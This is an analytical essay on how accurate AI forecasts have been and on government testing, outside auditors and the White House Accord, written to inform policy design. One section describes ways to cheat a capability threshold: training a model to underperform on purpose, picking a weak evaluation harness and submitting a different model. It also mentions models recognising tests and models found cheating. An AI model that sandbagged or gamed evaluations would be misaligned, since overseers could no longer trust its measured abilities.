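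In a tournament, people answer many questions over months and receive a score, and sometimes a prize. In a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens. A trader who thinks the event has a 60% chance will buy at 30 cents, which pushes the price up, so the price is a rough forecast that combines the traders' views. Markets work best for events in the near future, because few people want to tie up their money for twenty years.

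Many tournaments use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Score = (p − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, and one who gave it 60% scores 0.16. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.36. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% every time. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* reports that users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, did somewhat better than 0.25 on yes-or-no questions about AI. Their combined forecast scored 0.207, and the forecast the site made by combining their predictions with its own method scored 0.182.

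The Brier score rewards people for reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes an event is 60% likely can expect a score of 0.24 from reporting 60%, 0.33 from reporting 90% and 0.49 from reporting 10%.

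Prizes can weaken this incentive. If only the best of several hundred contestants wins anything, an honest forecaster will probably finish behind someone who exaggerated and got lucky. Brier scores also can't fairly rank people who answered different questions, because a forecaster can score better just by answering easier ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes this problem in its own rankings.

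Public statements have no scoring rule. A company leader who says that AI will transform medicine within a few years may attract investors and recruits immediately, and the statement will be hard to prove wrong later. The forum post *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI* argues that this rewards vagueness and discourages people from making exact predictions. FutureSearch notes that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and that those who do generally don't update them.

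### Todd's review of 18 months

Todd's review found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, and the review also scores Todd's own forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
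| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon measured by METR, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most other people's and still much too low. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. Todd also misjudged growth from low scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but three more doublings at the same speed bring the score to 32%.

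The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86 if the September solution stands. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict this progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

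Not every forecast was too low. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. But even AI 2027, which was among the most accurate forecasts, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

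"Slightly too optimistic" understates the error in company leaders' forecasts. Todd suggests that people would have done well to assume that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18. If it takes 18, the forecast is off by only a year, but the work has taken three times as long as predicted. At the same ratio, something promised for 2030 would arrive in the late 2030s.

Todd had a stake in the result. In March 2025 Todd published an article arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people, had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. Many readers accused the article of repeating company hype, so a review showing that forecasts were too low defends it. But the review describes Todd's own forecasting errors in detail, and the benchmark results in the table are public.

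### A survey with its questions fixed in advance

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked people to forecast a fixed list of figures for the end of that year. Fixing the list in advance kept reviewers from later choosing which forecasts to score. Epoch AI analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

The 421 participants came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of this ending extremely badly above 10%. They were much more worried about AI than the general public and expected faster progress.

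| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
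| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecast was close on most benchmarks but far too low on revenue. One reason was that the survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for December was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Participants could also give a range they were 80% sure contained the answer. These ranges contained the answer 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified but only 58% of the time for revenue.

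Some participants gave too much weight to incentives when forecasting Cybench scores. They expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because these might bring more scrutiny, but the reported scores rose.

The near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. Forecasts made before OpenAI announced o3's score in December 2024 had a median about 30 points too low, while those made afterwards had a median about 10 points too high, so the errors partly cancelled out. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3's reported score of 24% already exceeded the earlier group's median forecast for a year later. The later independent forecasters had started from OpenAI's own figure, which was higher than any score Epoch AI got when it tested o3.

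Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI's models reached the higher level in all three. The Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49 average 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, and these partly tested whether people could predict OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, during the year, so nobody could score that question.

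### A ledger of the loudest predictions

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects "the loudest public predictions about AI". By 4 September it had settled five of its 11 predictions. The one success was a prediction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four failures were:

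- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that people should stop training as radiologists.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code by late 2025.
- Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

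Three of the four failures came from the heads of AI companies. But the list is weak evidence of how accurate company leaders usually are, because extreme predictions get the most attention. Suppose 27 executives guess when AI will reach some milestone, and their guesses are correct on average. If newspapers repeat only the earliest guess, readers will see one that is far too early, for the same reason that the top-scoring of 27 equally good chatbots gets too high a rating. The list also has only five predictions. Even if half of all famous predictions come true, a set of five would contain at most one success 19% of the time.

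The order in which predictions settle adds to the problem, because the early results come mostly from people who expected fast progress. The ledger can mark "by 2025" as a failure once the year is over, but a prediction that human-level AI is at least a decade away stays open for years unless AI gets there sooner. The list also changes. AI Forecast Ledger had 12 predictions in mid-August, but one of them, about AI agents earning revenue, was gone three weeks later.

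The ledger's results also depend on its grading rules. Hinton's forecast was mainly that AI would outperform radiologists, but the ledger grades it by whether the number of radiologists fell. That number rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, which shows that his advice to stop training radiologists was bad, but not how well AI reads scans. The ledger also treats Yudkowsky's side of a bet as a plain prediction, although two people can bet on an event they both think unlikely if one thinks it more likely than the other does.

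In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would write 90% of all code within three to six months, The Information reported. By January 2026 AI was writing between 70% and 90% of the code at Anthropic, according to a company spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2026). Fortune also cites a study that found AI had written about 29% of recent Python functions by US programmers on GitHub. The prediction was therefore far off for all code, but roughly right for Anthropic, a few months late. Both count as misses under the ledger's pass-or-fail rule, while Todd's approach, which measures how late an event was, would treat the Anthropic result as a small error.

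Amodei also seemed to claim that the prediction had come true. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* calls this claim "probably false in a straightforward sense" and notes that Amodei had an incentive to suggest that the prediction was right and that AI was progressing quickly.

Another way to choose predictions is to take everything one source has published. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the industry, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next year and grades them in the following one. Of 69 predictions since 2018, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Grading every prediction means that failures can't be left out, but the report still chooses and grades its own predictions. Whether a 48% success rate is good also depends on how likely the events seemed beforehand. It would be excellent if everyone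 else had given each event a 10% chance.

| Record | Which forecasts it includes | Main result | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | Recent forecasts by several groups, mostly with numbers and dates | Nearly everyone too slow | Typical forecasts of test scores and revenue were too low |
| AI Digest survey | Every answer to a fixed list | Close on most benchmarks, half the true revenue | People who follow AI closely can forecast benchmarks a year ahead |
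| AI Forecast Ledger | The loudest predictions | One of five settled predictions correct | Famous predictions with early deadlines deserve suspicion |
| State of AI Report | All its own yearly predictions | 33 of 69 correct | Its authors are right about half the time, by their own grading |

The records also cover different subjects. Most of Todd's examples concern how models perform on tests, while several of the ledger's failures concern jobs. AI can beat every forecast on a mathematics benchmark while employers change slowly, so both records can be accurate.

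### Is it 2028 or 2050?

Long-range forecasts differ by decades. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put the arrival of AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has given "minimal AGI" a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Much of this gap comes from forecasters defining AGI differently.

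| Forecaster | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | AI outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2050 |
| Median superforecaster | The same | 2047 |
| Shane Legg | An AI agent can do the mental tasks that most people typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI has human-level mental ability across a broad range | 2028 or 2029 |

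The institute's standard is much higher than Legg's, because a single occupation in which AI is still worse than good professionals would delay the date. Legg also defines a "full AGI" that covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. The Decoder reports that he expected it three to six years after the minimal kind, which is still well before 2047. Definitions therefore explain only part of the disagreement. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years. He had previously said five to ten.

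Experts also gave the 2050 figure on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, a condition headlines tend to leave out. The median expert put the chance of arrival before 2100 at 80%. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40% (half of 80%), and the chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

Panellists were also forecasting when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which could be later than when it arrived. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* say the institute revised an earlier report after critics, including titotal, objected to how it had presented answers to another question about what other people would say.

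The panel's short-range forecasts give some reason to expect AGI sooner. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert predicted that METR's longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030. Reaching eight hours from 3.1 requires about 1.4 doublings, which would take five months at METR's recent rate or ten at the older one. Unless growth slows sharply, the experts will be wrong by about three years. But completing an eight-hour software task is a much narrower goal than outperforming professionals in every office job, so this error can't simply be subtracted from 2050.

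### Anthropic's staff and the public

Employees of AI companies expect faster progress than almost anyone else. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of responding Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the responding staff, but only 5% of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

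Anthropic conducted the survey in August and received answers from 10,980 adults and 1,334 of its employees. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do and how it would affect employment. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, by about the same amount. The researchers concluded that the groups had different experiences of AI rather than different theories about the economy. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of other Americans.

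Experience is a plausible explanation, but the survey can't separate it from self-interest or from who chooses to work at Anthropic. Many employees stand to gain if the company succeeds, and people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to work there. METR's 2025 trial also showed that programmers can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them.

### Stakes, information or method

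A personal stake best explains the errors of company leaders. They see unreleased models, so they should be better informed than outsiders, and Todd found that they were closer to the truth. Their errors were mostly in the direction that helps them raise money and recruit. This is weak evidence of dishonesty, because someone who spends a career building AI may sincerely believe that it will arrive soon.

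Stakes explain the other groups' errors less well. The AI Digest participants had based their careers and worries on rapid progress more than most people, yet they predicted only half the revenue that AI companies earned. Those who expected very advanced AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later. Prize money doesn't seem to remove the errors either. In an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

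Superforecasters were furthest behind in Todd's review, most likely because of their method. People who forecast elections and wars do well by assuming that unusual trends will fade, and Todd made a similar assumption about the faster progress of 2024. Superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. On a scale of AI's expected impact by 2040, where 7 is the most important technology of a decade and 8 the most important of a century, their average rose by 0.39 points in nine months, compared with 0.20 for experts. On some questions, they now expect faster progress than the experts do. For example, they expect an eight-hour time horizon in 2028, two years before the experts do.

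AI researchers predicted that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem in 2054. They had plenty of technical knowledge, so their error can't come from a general lack of information. They may have lacked recent information, since they answered just as models that reason at length were beginning to appear. The public probably has the least information of any group and little reason to look for more. Its median forecast for when AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon was 2037.

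## Government testing bodies and outside auditors

Governments have to make decisions about AI long before anyone knows which forecasters were right. If they measured AI progress themselves, they would depend less on forecasts and on figures from companies. Jess Whittlestone, then a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued for this in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021).

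### What governments could measure

The proposal covers both AI products already on sale and abilities still emerging. For products, it followed the example of face recognition testing. In 2018, researchers found that commercial systems worked worse for people of some genders and skin types. A year later NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred systems and found significant differences between groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to repeat such tests continuously, because companies keep updating their products after an audit.

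They suggested tracking emerging abilities through benchmark scores, publications, and the data and computing power behind new results. A government could compare progress on ImageNet with progress on harder versions made of confusing photographs or cartoons, to see whether reliability was improving as fast as accuracy. It could also pay for tests where none existed, as in robotics.

| What a government would learn | What it could decide |
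|---|---|
| Whether a product still meets the rules after an update | Whether to enforce them |
| Which products are fairest or use least energy | How to rank them for buyers |
| How to test safety in a standard way | What a company must show in an assessment |
| Where other countries are ahead | Where to invest or cooperate |
| Which research fields are moving or stuck | What to fund |
| That an ability such as hacking is improving fast | Whether to prepare defences early |

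Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would pay for measurement that served their own commercial interests. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath only partly fits that prediction, because Epoch AI also used the benchmark to publish results that embarrassed OpenAI.

One of their assumptions is now outdated. They expected governments to test only what any customer could buy, and ruled out privileged access to companies' internal information. That limit made the idea easier to accept and would have suited Clark's employer. But METR's estimate that Anthropic had sped up relied partly on models that nobody outside the company could buy. A government that tested only products would have learned of those models later.

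### An American test of a Chinese model

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In the ExploitBench test, the model receives a known weakness in a piece of software and has to build a working attack. In The Last One, it has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

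| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, scenarios in which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last One, steps completed | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The overall scores come from Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026), and the other figures from InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench without completing a single attack of the most serious kind, so the benchmark must reward partial progress. The American models look less than twice as good as Kimi K3 on the network test but far better at full attacks, so the choice of row matters. Kimi K3 got through the whole network once in ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under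 1% to about 45%.

Politicians quickly used these results to make claims about national leadership. Howard Lutnick, who heads the Commerce Department and therefore CAISI, cited the report. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, used it to argue that the panic over Kimi should stop and that Trump's light regulation was working, which is a broader conclusion than a hacking test can support.

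Critics had already accused CAISI of national bias over its 2025 report on another Chinese company, DeepSeek. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had presented ordinary weaknesses of an open model as a foreign threat. CAISI had also scored models on how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, but had no matching test for American narratives. A tester can favour one side through what it tests and how it presents the results, even if every score is accurate.

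The Kimi K3 results are less open to that charge, because an attack either works or doesn't, and a British agency shared responsibility for them. Their main weakness is that the report didn't name the American models, so readers can't repeat the comparison or tell whether those models were on general sale.

AISI's later work also shows how quickly such a result goes out of date. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, December 2026) reports that Moonshot's October model matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. American companies were still ahead, but AISI had estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

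CAISI could test Kimi K3 without Moonshot's help because anyone can download it. It needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased American models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that a June order asks companies for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites a consultant who said Trump delayed the stricter version after objections from industry and Sacks. If that is right, Sacks opposed a longer government review in May and cited a government test as evidence for light regulation in July.

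### Britain's trend reports

AISI tests models from many companies and combines the results into trends. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) drew on more than 30 models. The average success rate on beginner-level hacking tasks rose from about 10% in early 2024 to 50% in late 2025. The length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months.

This is close to what Whittlestone and Clark had in mind, except that AISI has the privileged access they had ruled out. British taxpayers pay for the tests, and AISI chooses them and writes up the results. It can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. The government department that runs AISI also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, and in 2025 it signed partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI. The need for developers' consent and the department's interest in investment both give AISI reason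 to soften its criticism. Its published work shows little sign of this, and includes the finding that all five models in one set of tests had cheated.

### Outside evaluation in Europe

The European Union has gone further towards requiring outside evaluation. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lets developers show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs its safety chapter agrees to bring in qualified independent evaluators for models that could pose a systemic risk. The evaluators must get adequate access, information and time, and the code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and the model's answers without permission, which protects secret tests better than FrontierMath's original arrangements did.

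But the developer chooses the evaluators and normally pays them. It can go without them if the model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early and finds nobody suitable. If it finds nobody, it has to account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The evaluators control the publication of their findings, within the limits of confidentiality. The developer sends a full report to the EU's AI Office and may publish only a summary.

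The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint its own experts, demand access to a model and impose fines. Having a public body pick the tester addresses the conflict of interest more directly than the code does.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator should also check it independently, and an independent board committee should oversee the results.

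The Accord originally had no dates. In December the White House announced that the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) would form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They are also to announce a plan for technical safety controls by that date and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on the last day, because, as Stan points out, no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

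The government has announced no way to enforce the commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

It also doesn't define what qualifications an auditor needs, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) notes in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could help design a company's safety controls, then assess them under a narrow brief and issue a favourable report. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation.

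| | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Guaranteed access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US taxpayers | The government | None to unreleased models, which companies share voluntarily | The government |
| AISI | British taxpayers | The government | None to unreleased models, which companies share voluntarily | AISI, within its agreements with companies |
| EU code | Normally the developer | The developer | "Adequate" access for evaluators | Evaluators for their findings, the developer for its summary |
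| White House Accord | The developer, unless it arranges otherwise | The developer | Not specified | Not specified |

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on whether it matters who picks and pays an auditor was on pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required each plant to hire a private auditor to measure its pollution, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the plant's business.

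For two years, the researchers changed the rules for a randomly chosen half of the plants. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid each auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives rather than a change in skill.

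Actual pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. If readings followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd. The worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made the largest cuts.

The experiment is strong evidence against letting AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, as the Accord allows. It doesn't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant down, whereas nobody can punish a company for breaking the Accord, so more honest AI audits might inform the public without changing how companies behave.

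Pollution is also easier to check. A second technician can put a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar reading. Two competent evaluators can get very different scores from the same model, as happened with ARC-AGI-3, so a difference between their scores doesn't prove dishonesty. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, so the researchers could see that readings clustered below the limit. A regulator couldn't find such a pattern with six companies. And if there were only a handful of qualified evaluators, assigning them by lottery would often give a company the one it wanted.

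### Measuring the automation of AI research

Auditors also need to know what to measure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. They argue that benchmarks mostly test programming and miss other parts of the work, such as choosing which ideas to pursue. Benchmarks also can't show whether people are still catching AI's mistakes.

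Their central concept is the oversight gap, the difference between how much supervision AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could shrink the gap by giving researchers more time to check results, or widen it by producing more work than anyone can read. The metrics therefore cover three subjects:

- How much research AI does, using tests, controlled trials, staff surveys, researchers' time, headcount and spending.
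- How fast AI is improving, and whether safety research is keeping up with research that makes models more capable.
- How well people supervise the work, using the permissions companies give AI systems, the errors that slip through and incidents in which a system works against its developers.

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and suggest four metrics to start with. These are the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents of subversion, how companies divide their computing power, and the capital share of research spending, which is the part spent on things like computers rather than people.

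Suppose a company spends $9 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on researchers, so its capital share is 90%. If spending on computing rises to $19 billion the next year and spending on researchers stays the same, the share rises to 95%. AI may have taken over work that people used to do, or the company may simply be running larger experiments. Figures on headcount and researchers' time would help distinguish these explanations, which is why Chan and colleagues want the metrics read together.

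A government could use the figures to decide when to send inspectors. If AI's share of high-stakes decisions rose from 10% to 40% while reviewers found twice as many errors in the AI's work, the government would have reason to ask the company for an explanation. It could also set minimum levels of human involvement, or check whether a legal threshold still matched the pace of research. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in a dispute over outside communications suggests that this protection is as necessary as the reporting.

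Chan and colleagues suggest that a government could combine companies' figures into industry totals to protect trade secrets. This works poorly with so few companies, because if two of them account for nearly all the spending, each can estimate the other's figure by subtracting its own from the total. The government could instead publish broad ranges and let a small group of officials see the exact figures.

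### A threshold rule and how to cheat it

Suppose a law requires a company to notify the government and submit to inspection once any model it uses, released or not, can complete 50% of a set of 100 AI research tasks without help. Inspection would cost the company $100 million in delays. Its newest model can really complete 55% of the tasks.

The company could repeat the test until it got a low score. A single honestly run test has about a 13% chance of producing a score below 50% by luck. If the company runs five tests, each with fresh tasks of the same difficulty, and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to 51%. This is the same selective reporting as the best-of-27 trick from Chatbot Arena, except that the company picks the lowest score instead of the highest. Registering every test in advance and counting all the results would fix this.

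The company could also train the model to fail. If it knows the tasks, it can lower the score from 55% to 49% by training the model to refuse just six of the 55 it can solve. Secret tasks make this much harder, because the company would have to weaken the model's general research ability or teach it to recognise tests. But the company can see the tasks when the model runs on its own servers, so the tester needs new tasks for each test and a ban on the company keeping the old ones.

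A weak harness would be harder to spot. Suppose three evaluators, each using its preferred harness, would get scores of 55%, 52% and 44% from the same model. A company that can choose its evaluator will hire the third, which gives the lowest score. If the government assigns evaluators by lot, the company gets that one only a third of the time. If a central fund pays the fee, evaluators have no reason to keep their harnesses weak to attract customers.

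Re-testing can deter the remaining cheating if the penalty is large enough. If a second team re-tests one model in five and always catches cheating, the penalty must exceed $500 million to deter a company that would save $100 million by cheating. In practice the second team would miss some cases, so the penalty would have to be higher.

It would also have to avoid punishing bad luck. A model's scores on two properly run tests of 100 tasks each can easily differ by 10 points by chance, and only a gap of about 14 points would be strong evidence that something was wrong. With 1,000 tasks, a gap of 4 or 5 points would be enough. But METR has had trouble finding enough long tasks even for its own suite, so a regulator would do better to re-test models with suspicious scores several times than to fine a company over one low score.

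None of this works if the company submits a different model from the one it uses, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. Inspectors would need the company's internal records to confirm they had tested the right model. I think this check matters more than the exact threshold, because a company that controls which model gets tested can get almost any result it likes.

### Can a tester be outside the industry?

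*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that tests of AI come from the same ecosystem as AI itself, under the same competitive pressures, so developers and models adapt to whatever the evaluators look for. A better test would only give companies something new to adapt to. The article compares this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while they ran.

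The article overstates the problem when it describes models as adapting while evaluators are testing them. A model normally learns between versions, when its developer trains it, so evaluators have time to change the test. But the comparison with Volkswagen has become more apt since models began to recognise tests, as Claude Fable 5.2 seemed to do in peralice's experiment.

The Volkswagen case also shows the best response to a gamed test, which is to measure the same thing where the company doesn't expect it. Researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads, rather than making the laboratory test stricter. One car emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. For AI, the equivalent would be to compare test scores with records of real work and incidents after release. Issues in Science and Technology notes that monitoring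 after release is still underdeveloped.

The article also proposes practical remedies: letting tests expire unless someone shows that they still measure what they should, and using several evaluators with different incentives. A government agency, a non-profit worried about AI risk and a firm of auditors will each have some bias, but probably not the same one. Using several evaluators helps only if the company being evaluated doesn't set the terms for all of them. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation can produce meaningful oversight, and METR's heavily redacted report is a reason to doubt that it can.

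### Cost, secrecy and speed

Outside measurement is expensive, and Desai warns that small developers might not be able to afford it, but the cost is trivial for the largest companies. METR's project at Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's work. Doing the same at all six signatories twice a year would take about seven full-time staff. Even if each cost $1 million a year, including computing, the total of $7 million would be a tiny fraction of what the companies earn. A levy on companies above a certain size could pay for it without burdening anyone else. It may be harder to find seven people with the right skills who don't want to work for the companies than to raise the money.

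Companies also have secrets to protect, and a government office that held the training methods of all six would be an obvious target for spies. That risk is a good reason to let inspectors examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions, but it doesn't justify letting the company decide what the government may see. The public version could leave things out, as long as the inspectors made the final decision about what to remove and disclosed how much their conclusions depended on the removed material.

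The hardest objection to answer is that reviews are slow compared with AI progress. At the recent rate measured by METR, the time horizon of the best models grows by about a fifth in 30 days and by nearly four-fifths in 90. A 90-day review before release would delay a model for most of the time it takes the horizon to double, which is why companies fought it. But a 30-day review leaves little time to find and fix a problem, and an annual trend report could describe models with horizons a tenth as long as those of the latest ones.

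A government could avoid most of this delay by testing earlier. If inspectors had standing access to the models a company uses internally, they could test them in the months before release, and the final review would only have to cover what had changed. But the company would have to let the government see its best models before customers did.
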